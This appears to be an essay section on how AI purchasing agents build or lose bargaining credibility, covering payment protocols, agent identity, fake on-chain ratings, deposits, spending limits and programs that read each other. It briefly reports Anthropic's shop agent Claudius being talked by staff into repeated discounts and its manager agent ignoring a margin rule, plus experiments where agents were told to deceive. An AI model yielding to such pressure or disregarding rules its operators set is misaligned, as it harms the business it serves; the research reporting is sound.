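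Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a merchant can check a digital signature to confirm that a request comes from an agent Visa has approved. VentureBeat reports that Visa vets each agent before issuing it a signing key. According to Visa's 2025 announcement, the merchant also learns whether the agent intends to look at a product or buy it. From these checks, a seller of bearings could learn that the purchasing agent is genuine, but not how it bargained last month.

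Mastercard's Verifiable Intent comes closer to an interaction log. According to Mastercard, it records who authorised the agent, what instructions the agent received, and the interaction with the merchant that led to a purchase. But the record is meant to settle disputes over that purchase. The Paypers reports that each party sees only what it needs for fraud prevention or dispute resolution, so the next seller the agent deals with would probably see none of the record.

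The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard that FIDO working groups are now developing further. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of signed authorisation, called mandates. The merchant and the shopping agent hold the mandate for the goods, and payment companies hold the one for the payment. Bargaining happens outside the protocol, so if the shopping agent threatened to leave and then paid $100, the mandates would show the $100 but not the threat.

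AP2 could still help an agent prove that it walked away from an offer. Under the protocol, a merchant signs its offer before the agent accepts it. An agent that left at that point could keep the first seller's signed offer of $100 and the other supplier's receipt for $104. Together they would show that it had turned down the lower price, which an ordinary sales record can't show. They wouldn't show that it had made a threat, and it might have left for another reason, such as slow delivery. The documentation doesn't describe this use or specify how long anyone must keep the records.

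### Who backed down

A seller that learns the agent backed down still has to decide whose behaviour it has learned about. Chan and colleagues point out that a past incident could be attached to one instance, one user, one version of a system or all its versions. A record attached to an instance would be nearly useless if the manufacturer opens a new session for every order, because each instance would negotiate only once.

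*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends that an agent's identity link its operator, its model or software version, what it is allowed to do and spend, and evidence of its past behaviour. A seller would then know which of these had changed since the agent backed down, but would still have to judge which had caused it to back down.

In the earlier example, a seller thinks the agent is equally likely to be firm or soft, and one ordinary concession lowers the chance that it is firm from 50% to 14%. The seller might also think there is a 60% chance that the manufacturer's instructions determine how firm the agent is, and a 40% chance that the language model does. If the manufacturer then replaces the model and keeps the instructions, there is a 60% chance that the old evidence still applies. The chance that the agent is firm becomes 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 29%. The same method gives the other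 figures, as long as the seller can't read the new instructions.

| What the seller now faces | Chance that it is firm |
|---|---|
| The same agent, unchanged | 14% |
| A new model with the old instructions | 29% |
| The old model with new instructions | 36% |
| Another manufacturer's agent running the same model | 36% |
| A new model with new instructions | 50% |

The last figure holds only if the manufacturer had nothing to do with the retreat. If it conceded because it was short of cash, and still is, replacing all the software changes nothing. The second figure would also be too high if the developer trains all its models to be accommodating. In Renshon and colleagues' experiments, people judging countries similarly divided a reputation between leader and state, but nobody seems to have measured how sellers divide it for software.

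### A shopkeeper that kept its name

In spring 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and many other people then used those discounts to get it to lower prices it had already quoted them. After one employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

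Claudius's shop provides the closest thing to field evidence that conceding invites further demands. The evidence is weak because the shop wasn't compared with one that refused the first requests, and the employees set out from the start to make Claudius misbehave. Someone who sees a colleague pay less may also ask for the same price because it seems fair, not because they think the seller gives in easily. No published field study seems to have measured whether a deployed agent's concession leads others to challenge it more.

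The shop's record shows more about the effect of updates. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius kept its name but ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with new instructions and better tools. It also got a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. After that, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. A customer who relied on Claudius's old record would have expected far more discounts than it now gave.

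But Claudius was still lenient in other ways. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager had told Claudius not to price anything below a 50% margin, yet approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A seller that obtained the purchasing agent's instructions could be misled in the same way, because a language model may not apply a strict rule it has been given.

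Anthropic suspected that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. It also noted that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect of two agents running on the same model. If that suspicion about training is right, much of Claudius's readiness to give in came from the developer and persisted through the updates. But Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools during the same period, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so part of the fall in discounts may reflect fewer requests.

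### A thousand copies

Unlike a state, a language model can be copied. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run many instances of it at once, and that the same weights can give different outputs even for the same input. Suppose a thousand manufacturers buy bearings through agents that run on one model. When one agent backs down, sellers learn something about the other 999, even though those agents haven't conceded anything. In the table above, the chance that any one of them is firm falls from 50% to 36%.

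The agent saved its own manufacturer $4,000 by staying and paying $100. If the news makes each other agent's next seller one percentage point more likely to insist on $100, the other manufacturers lose about $80,000 in total (999 × 0.01 × $8,000), and the manufacturer that conceded bears none of that loss. The developer might care, since its customers would get worse prices, and it could train the model to hold out more often. The developer would then have the same bargaining advantage as Schelling's union with its many employers, but some of its customers would lose orders that they would rather have paid $100 for.

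This works only while sellers know little about the model. If copies of it had conceded in 400 of a thousand negotiations, one more concession would raise the concession rate from 40.0% to 40.1%, and one walkout would lower it by about as little. A manufacturer that paid $104 to improve the reputation of a widely used model would waste its $4,000. Sellers might still learn something from the walkout about that manufacturer's own instructions or finances, which don't apply to the other copies.

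Sellers also have to know that the agents share a model. A signature that identifies the agent doesn't necessarily identify the model behind it. If sellers can't tell which agents share a model, they might treat each agent separately or blame AI purchasing agents in general.

### Starting again under a new name

A manufacturer whose agent has a bad record could register it again under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999), a draft of an article published in 2001, models what happens when anyone can do this at no cost. In the model, strangers meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma, and everyone can see what each name has done before. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who defect earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

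When players can't change their names, others can punish a defector the next time it plays, and nearly everyone cooperates. If players can change names freely, a defector can come back as a newcomer and escape the punishment. Cooperation then survives if newcomers put up with established players sometimes defecting against them, which Friedman and Resnick call paying one's dues.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gains 1 point and has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round. So the player is deterred only if it would lose at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, points by returning as a newcomer. This requires established players to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time, which lowers the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that when there are many players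 and a few of them make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better.

Sellers of bearings would have a further reason to distrust newcomers. In Friedman and Resnick's model everyone has the same motives, but some purchasing agents are softer than others, and the soft ones have more bad records to escape. Suppose 100 new agents start trading each month, half of them firm. As before, firm agents concede on 10% of ordinary orders and soft ones on 60%. If every agent that concedes on its first order returns the next month under a new name, eventually only 31% of the unfamiliar names that sellers meet will belong to firm agents, which will hurt the firm agents that really are new.

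Being able to change names easily also limits how much backing down can harm an agent. An agent that is worse off than a newcomer won't stay that way for long, because it can start again under a new name. An established agent therefore has little to lose by backing down if sellers treat newcomers well, but a lot to lose if they demand $100 and payment in advance from every unfamiliar buyer.

On the ERC-8004 registries, new names are easy to get. Xiong and colleagues found a single Ethereum transaction that registered 182 agents. The owner of a name can also transfer it, so a manufacturer might buy one with a good record, although the ledger would show the transfer. An agent may also have several names without its owner trying to hide anything. In the forum post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a developer describes having one agent on three blockchains, with three separate scores and nothing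 on the ledgers to prove that they belong to the same agent.

Charging for new names would discourage people from replacing them, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee large enough to deter rich participants can keep poor ones out. A manufacturer that saves $8,000 whenever a seller gives in would pay $500 for a new name, while a workshop that buys 50 bearings a year might not be able to afford its first.

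They preferred "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". A trusted intermediary would issue each person one name for a given market, using encryption so that even the intermediary couldn't tell which name belonged to whom. Participants could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust those who did. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue the name to the manufacturer, because it can't count copies of software as it can count people or companies. Sellers would then have a lasting record of the manufacturer, whichever model it used.

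### Scores and logs

A lasting name is of little use if its record is uninformative. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings labelled "review", with a median of 4. Some reviewers seem to have used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, so a 4 could be very good or very bad. Even on an agreed scale, a seller couldn't tell from a 4 out of 5 whether the purchasing agent had backed down, or whether the agent's alternative had cost $104 or $100.50.

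A full log could show both and would let each seller apply its own standard. When Sarker and colleagues' agents scored each other, they could treat an explained compromise differently from an unexplained reversal, but anyone who sees only the score can't tell the two apart. A version of ERC-8004 published by Ethereum lets anyone add a response to a rating, so the manufacturer could attach an explanation, preferably one that the other supplier had confirmed.

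Scores are also very cheap to fake. An agent's owner can't rate it directly but can do so from another account. If an agent has ten ratings averaging 80 out of 100, ten more ratings of 100 would raise its average to 90. Those ten ratings would cost under three cents at the median fee of $0.0027 each on Base, one of the three blockchains, whereas the purchasing agent would have to spend $4,000 to show its firmness by leaving. A seller or a rival could lower the agent's score just as cheaply. Where the registry doesn't limit the size of a rating, one extreme rating is enough to ruin a score. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, down to zero.

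Very few of the ratings come with evidence. On Base, 99.3% had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, and the figures for the other two blockchains were similar. Xiong and colleagues also traced where reviewers' first funds came from, and flagged 90.6% of the reviewers on Base as probably coordinated because they shared a source. Without their ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have none. A shared source doesn't prove coordination, since unrelated people might withdraw money from the same exchange. But a seller has reason enough to ignore the ratings, including any honest reports of a walkout, because so few come with evidence.

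Restricting who may rate an agent can let the agent block unfavourable ratings. In De Rossi and colleagues' draft, an agent had to authorise a customer before that customer could rate it. If the same rule applied to sellers rating buyers, a purchasing agent could refuse permission to any seller that had seen it back down. The registry now in use lets almost anyone rate an agent, which prevents this but makes fake ratings easy to submit.

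Published logs can also help later sellers. If the manufacturer publishes the $104 to excuse the retreat, the next seller may ask for $103. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID's issuer could hide sensitive details from some readers, or process them so that a reader learns only what is relevant. AP2 similarly requires an agent to share with each party only the principal's limits that the party needs to check the purchase. But the payment processor can receive the agent's budget, and AP2 allows a merchant to act as its own processor. A seller that did so might learn that the agent could have paid more.

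An independent record-keeper could instead certify that the agent's best alternative was at least 3% more expensive than the price it paid, without saying how much more. That would justify the concession at $100 while revealing less about the $104 alternative. But once such certificates were common, sellers would notice when an agent had conceded without one. If a manufacturer kept its prices private for ordinary commercial reasons, its agent would then appear to have backed down without good reason.

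## Being believed without displays of toughness

Few sellers today could learn that a purchasing agent walked away from an earlier negotiation, so the agent might do better to make backing down impossible or expensive in the current one, and prove this to the seller. Such an arrangement, called a commitment device, can make a threat credible even if the agent has no record.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. True claims are easier to prove than false ones, so Schelling's advice was to make the claim true. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who has seen the bet can accept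 $16,000 or keep the house.

### A deposit that makes leaving cheaper than conceding

The purchasing agent could do the same with its bearings. Compared with the $92 it wants, paying $100 costs the manufacturer an extra $8,000, while walking away and paying $104 elsewhere costs an extra $12,000. The agent will therefore concede, and a seller that knows these figures will ignore its threat to leave.

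Suppose the agent first gives an independent holder a deposit of 11, which it forfeits if it pays this seller more than $92. Conceding now costs 20 + 11 = 31, so the agent would rather leave and lose 30. Any deposit above 10, or $4,000, has this effect. The seller should then drop its price to $92, since it earns $8,000 by doing so and nothing by insisting. The agent gets its deposit back and has been believed without having to fight anyone.

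If the seller insists anyway, the agent has to leave and lose 30, instead of the 20 it would have lost without the deposit. The seller might insist because it has another buyer or wants to protect its own reputation. If the seller would certainly have insisted without the deposit, the deposit is worthwhile only if it makes the seller more than one-third likely to give in. At exactly one-third, the agent has a two-thirds chance of losing 30, for an expected loss of 20, the same as without the deposit.

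A deposit of 11 may also stop working if prices change. If the other supplier raises its price to $106, leaving would cost the agent 35, so it would rather concede and lose 31. A deposit of 50 would still work after that increase. But if the other supplier's plant burned down, the agent might have to choose between forfeiting $20,000 and going without bearings.

Schelling also saw that the third party might release the buyer from the commitment. The holder of the deposit gains only if the buyer concedes. A seller could therefore offer the holder a small sum to cancel the arrangement, and threaten to sell at $92 if it refused, which would leave the holder with nothing. Schelling suggested that betting with many people would make this too expensive. For a similar arrangement, he imagined institutions that would need a reputation for never renegotiating. The agent would then rely on the holder's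 reputation instead of its own. This is still an improvement, because a firm that holds thousands of deposits would lose far more by giving way once than a single manufacturer would.

The terms of the deposit must also define what counts as a concession. Schelling noted that a party's commitment to a wage is weaker when negotiators can replace part of the wage with benefits that can't be converted into money, because the party then has a way out. If the deposit covered only the price of the bearings, the seller could agree to $92 and add an $8 handling charge.

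Sellers can post deposits too. Schelling described two people bargaining by letter, each of whom may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. If both sign, there is no sale. Suppose the agent and the seller each decide whether to commit without knowing what the other has done. If only one commits, that side gets its price, and if neither does, they settle at $96. In the equilibrium where each is unsure what the other will do, the agent commits a third of the time and the seller half the time, so they lose one sale in six. On average, the agent saves $6,000 compared with paying $104, and the seller earns about $10,700. If neither could commit, the agent would save $8,000 and the seller would earn $12,000.

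### A limit the agent can't change

Another of Schelling's buyers is an agent whose board has authorised it to pay no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the agent gets its price. A purchasing agent's spending limit can work the same way, provided the seller can verify it and the manufacturer can't quickly raise it. If one phone call is enough to raise the limit, the seller can insist on $100 and wait for the call.

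The manufacturer should enforce the limit in its payment system, not just state it in the model's instructions, because the model may not apply it strictly, as happened in Anthropic's shop.

A firm limit can also protect the agent from other people's threats. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock, so threatening the driver is pointless. A seller would likewise gain nothing by threatening to delay a delivery unless it received a surcharge if the agent had no power to approve one. But the seller has to know about the limit before it commits to the threat. If it finds out afterwards, the delivery may be late and the seller still won't get its surcharge.

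The main drawback of a limit is that the agent loses deals it should have made. Suppose half of all sellers can afford to sell at $92, nine in ten can afford $96, and all can afford $100. Compared with paying $104, a limit of $92 saves $12,000 half the time, or $6,000 on average. A limit of $96 saves $8,000 nine times in ten, or $7,200 on average. With no limit, the agent pays $100 and saves $4,000. The manufacturer does best here with a limit of $96, which is above the lowest price it could hope for.

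### Contracts and mediators

The manufacturer can set a limit or post a deposit without the seller's consent. If the seller is willing to cooperate, the two sides can avoid threats altogether by signing a contract or letting a mediator decide.

Suppose a mediator publishes this rule. If both sides let the mediator decide, the price is $96. If only the agent does, the mediator refuses on its behalf to pay more than $92. If only the seller does, the mediator refuses to sell for less than $100. As long as they would otherwise have settled between $92 and $100, neither side can do better by keeping the decision to itself, whatever the other does. Neither has to look tough, but both have to trust the mediator to follow its rule. The mediator also has to know enough about both sides' costs to choose a price both can accept.

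*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such arrangements using six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four games that set self-interest against cooperation: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. When a game used a contract or mediator, the models proposed the terms and voted on them. A contract specified payments between players based on what each did. In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

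| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation: players see a new partner's record and the records of its past partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation: players see only the new partner's record | 0.32 |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

In theory, all of these arrangements except the first can sustain full cooperation between rational players. In practice, the models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Giving them a longer history tended to make reputation less effective.

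Some of the gap between mediators and contracts came from weaker models. GPT-4o, which often failed to let the mediator decide for it, averaged only 0.24 with a mediator. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to whichever models scored best, average scores with mediators, contracts and repeated meetings all rose to at least 0.99. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

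These results concern reputations for cooperating, not for resisting threats, since no player could threaten to walk out and then back down. Every contract in the experiment was also enforced perfectly and at no cost, whereas a manufacturer might need a court to enforce one. Still, the results suggest that language models could use a binding agreement more easily than they could draw the right conclusions from someone's past behaviour.

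### Programs that can read each other

A software agent could also show the seller the program that will make its decision. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which players submit programs that can read each other before acting. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched does worse than if both had cooperated. Neither has a reason to switch, so both cooperate even with no past or future dealings.

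Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the bearings example, these outcomes include every price from the seller's cost of $84 to the other supplier's price of $104. Two programs could agree on $92 and refuse to trade if either side changed its program, but they could do the same at $103. Readable programs can make a threat believable, but they don't determine which side gets the better price.

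The original programs are also fragile. If one programmer renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that behave alike are treated the same. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), earlier research found that this kind of simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also make new threats possible.

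Reading code well is harder than comparing it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top finishers ignored it because analysing it was so unreliable. Language models are better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when random strings replaced the names in the code. Models made more mistakes when a strategy involved chance.

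Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play repeated games. Each agent read its opponent's previous program before writing a new version. Agents told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents. All the agents ran on the same model, Kimi K2, so other models might deceive more successfully.

The behaviour of a purchasing agent built on a language model depends on billions of numbers, and inspecting them would not tell a seller when the agent will walk away. But the manufacturer could put a short program between the model and the bank account to reject any price above $92. The seller could easily read that program, but would still need proof that it was the one running.

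### Commitments that others might misread

So far, the seller has seen the agent's commitment correctly. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that even a tiny chance of error can ruin both commitment and reputation in the chain-store game. In their version, a tough incumbent chooses a plan for every market at the start and can't change it later, rather than being tough by nature. Entrants see the plan but have a small chance of mistaking it for another. With that chance of error, every entrant comes in and the incumbent never fights.

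Suppose entrants expect a tough incumbent to fight in some of 20 markets, with the last fight in market 12. Everyone will enter after that, so an ordinary incumbent would gain nothing by fighting in market 12 and would accommodate. Before market 12, the ordinary incumbent has acted exactly as a tough one would, so entrants have learned nothing and still think the incumbent is unlikely to be tough. The twelfth entrant therefore enters. Since the fight in market 12 deters nobody, a tough incumbent would do better not to plan it. The same reasoning rules out every earlier fight.

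If entrants could read an incumbent's plan perfectly, a tough incumbent could show that it would fight. When they might misread the plan, entrants who expect a particular one treat a report of any other as an error. Entrants also can't tell from the report whether the incumbent is tough, because an ordinary incumbent can announce the same plan without giving anything up.

The deposit has a similar weakness. Suppose posting it costs a $400 fee, and sellers misread 1% of notices, sometimes missing a deposit and sometimes seeing one that isn't there. A seller certain that the agent had posted a deposit would drop its price even if it saw no notice, because it would assume an error. The agent could then save $400 by not posting one. A seller that foresaw this would expect no deposit and would ignore any notice it saw.

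This is the most serious objection to commitment devices, but it doesn't show they must fail. Adolph and Wolfstetter don't let the incumbent commit to a random plan. They acknowledge that in a simpler game by the economist Kyle Bagwell, allowing random choices adds an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value.

The deposit example has such an equilibrium too. The agent posts a deposit 99% of the time. Sellers that see a notice always drop their price, and sellers that see none insist on $100 about 5% of the time, just often enough to make the fee worth paying. The agent loses about $400 per order on average, compared with $8,000 if it had to concede. Adolph and Wolfstetter think the usual methods of choosing between equilibria favour the one where commitment fails. Players would lose by departing from that equilibrium, whereas players that choose at random are indifferent between their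 options. But it requires sellers to ignore a notice that is right 99% of the time, which seems strange for a real seller.

The agent can also make errors much rarer by having the deposit holder sign the notice digitally, so that the seller itself can check the signature as often as it likes. In the formal model, any chance of error is enough to cause the problem, but a real seller that has checked a signature twice is unlikely to think it misread it. The seller is more likely to misunderstand what the deposit covers.

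### Proof of the disputed fact

Proof is useful only if it settles what the other side doubts. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that estimate a product's value from different information. Suppose they negotiate over a custom part that nobody else makes, and both follow a rule that the buyer should keep 20% of the part's value. The seller's agent thinks the part is worth $125, so it asks for $100. The buyer's agent thinks it is worth $115, so it won't pay more than $92. They fail to trade even though they agree on how to set a fair price.

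Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule wouldn't help, because the two agents disagree about the value. Proof of the information behind the $125 estimate might help, because the buyer's agent could then raise its own estimate. If the buyer's agent instead suspected the seller's agent of breaking its rule to overcharge, it would need proof that the rule was followed.

The same applies to a threat to leave. Visa's confirmation that the agent is genuine doesn't help a seller that doubts the threat. The seller needs to know that the manufacturer has set a limit of $92, that the manufacturer can't raise it in time, and that the payment system will enforce it. If the seller is 90% sure of each and the doubts are independent, it should estimate a chance of about 73% that the agent will leave. It gains by insisting on its price only if that chance is below 50%, so it should lower the price.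 If it is only 75% sure of each, the chance falls to 42% and it should insist. Xie similarly multiplies the strength of the evidence at each stage of a pricing decision.

Better proof can also let both sides demand less. In one of Xie's numerical examples, when the seller can't prove what pricing rule its agent follows, it lets the agent charge whatever earns most, and the buyer protects itself by requiring at least 25% of the estimated value. With proof, the seller restrains its agent and the buyer requires only 5%. The seller's payoff rises by about 29% before subtracting the cost of the proof. This is only one example from a theoretical model, but it suggests that companies may give their agents rigid limits partly because they can't verify what other companies' agents will do.

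Companies may still provide too little proof, because the seller pays for it while some of the benefit goes to the buyer, which no longer has to investigate. A manufacturer that paid to certify its agent's limit could face the same problem, since the certificate would also save sellers from investigating. A marketplace that certified limits for all its members could split the cost among everyone who benefits.

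### A reputation for honesty

Others might still believe an agent without any of these devices if it has a reputation for telling the truth. In *The Might of the Pen* (2003), Sartori models diplomacy as cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice to make. States have different interests in different disputes, so a state that gives way today may still intend to fight over something else tomorrow. If others catch it bluffing, they are less likely to believe it for a while. This gives states a reason to be honest, which is why others can usually believe them. In *Honest Threats* (2002), Guisinger and Smith likewise trace credibility to the future benefits of an honest record, which they contrast with a reputation for resolve, power or strength.

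In a later book, Sartori argues that states can make their threats more credible by sometimes openly giving way when an issue isn't worth a fight. By that argument, the purchasing agent could make its next threat more believable by paying $100 without first threatening to leave. If it threatened to leave and then paid, it would need an excuse for backing down. Schelling warned that conceding after a commitment can make the commitment look like a fraud and cast doubt on any new one.

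The agent has to gain more from honesty than from bluffing. Suppose the other supplier charges $96 on one order in five and $104 on the rest. An honest agent threatens to leave over a $100 price only when the other supplier charges $96. Three quarters of sellers believe the threat and drop their price to $92, while the rest have other buyers and insist on $100 regardless. Being believed saves the agent $4,000 on 15% of its orders, or an average of $600 per order.

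When the alternative is $104, a bluff would have a 75% chance of saving $8,000, which is worth $6,000 on average. In the other 25% of cases, the seller would insist, the agent would have to concede, and others would learn that it had bluffed. Honesty is the better choice only if exposure costs the agent at least $24,000, which is the value of being believed on 40 orders. A manufacturer that buys every month would need more than three years to place that many. A reputation for honesty therefore also depends on plenty of future business, a lasting name, and a record that includes threats.

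Honesty also doesn't make an agent resolute, as GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's simulation showed. An honest purchasing agent would get a price of $92 from most sellers when it had a good alternative, but it would pay $100 whenever its alternative cost $104. To get a lower price in that case, it would need a deposit, a limit or a reputation for resolve.

### When a costly display would still help

Sacrificing something to show toughness could still be useful where nobody can enforce a commitment. Two companies in different countries might not trust the same court or deposit holder, or the seller might be unable to check a digital proof. If the seller can see the agent's record, an earlier walkout may be the only evidence that the agent will keep its commitment.

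Walking out could also help when the manufacturer can't describe future disputes in advance. A deposit works well for a price, but a buyer might also have to stand firm over late deliveries, poor quality or a change in payment terms. Setting up a separate deposit for each would be impractical, and sellers would look for gaps. A walkout over price might make sellers more careful about these other matters, though evidence from states suggests that reputations carry over best between similar disputes.

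Sellers may also doubt that the manufacturer will stand by a commitment. They might read the agent's $92 limit and still suspect that someone will raise it when the agent is about to leave. If the agent leaves and pays $104 elsewhere, other sellers learn that the manufacturer accepted the loss. Sellers may need to see a new kind of limit or deposit hold once or twice in this way before they take it seriously.

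Finally, a display of toughness might cost less than using a commitment device repeatedly. At $400 per deposit, the manufacturer's fees for ten orders would total $4,000, as much as one walkout. Fees for 50 orders would total $20,000, so one walkout would be much cheaper if it convinced sellers for that long. For this to happen, sellers would have to see the walkout and believe that the agent hadn't changed since. Test results showing how the agent really bargains could undo the effect, as could signs that the manufacturer was tired of paying for walkouts.
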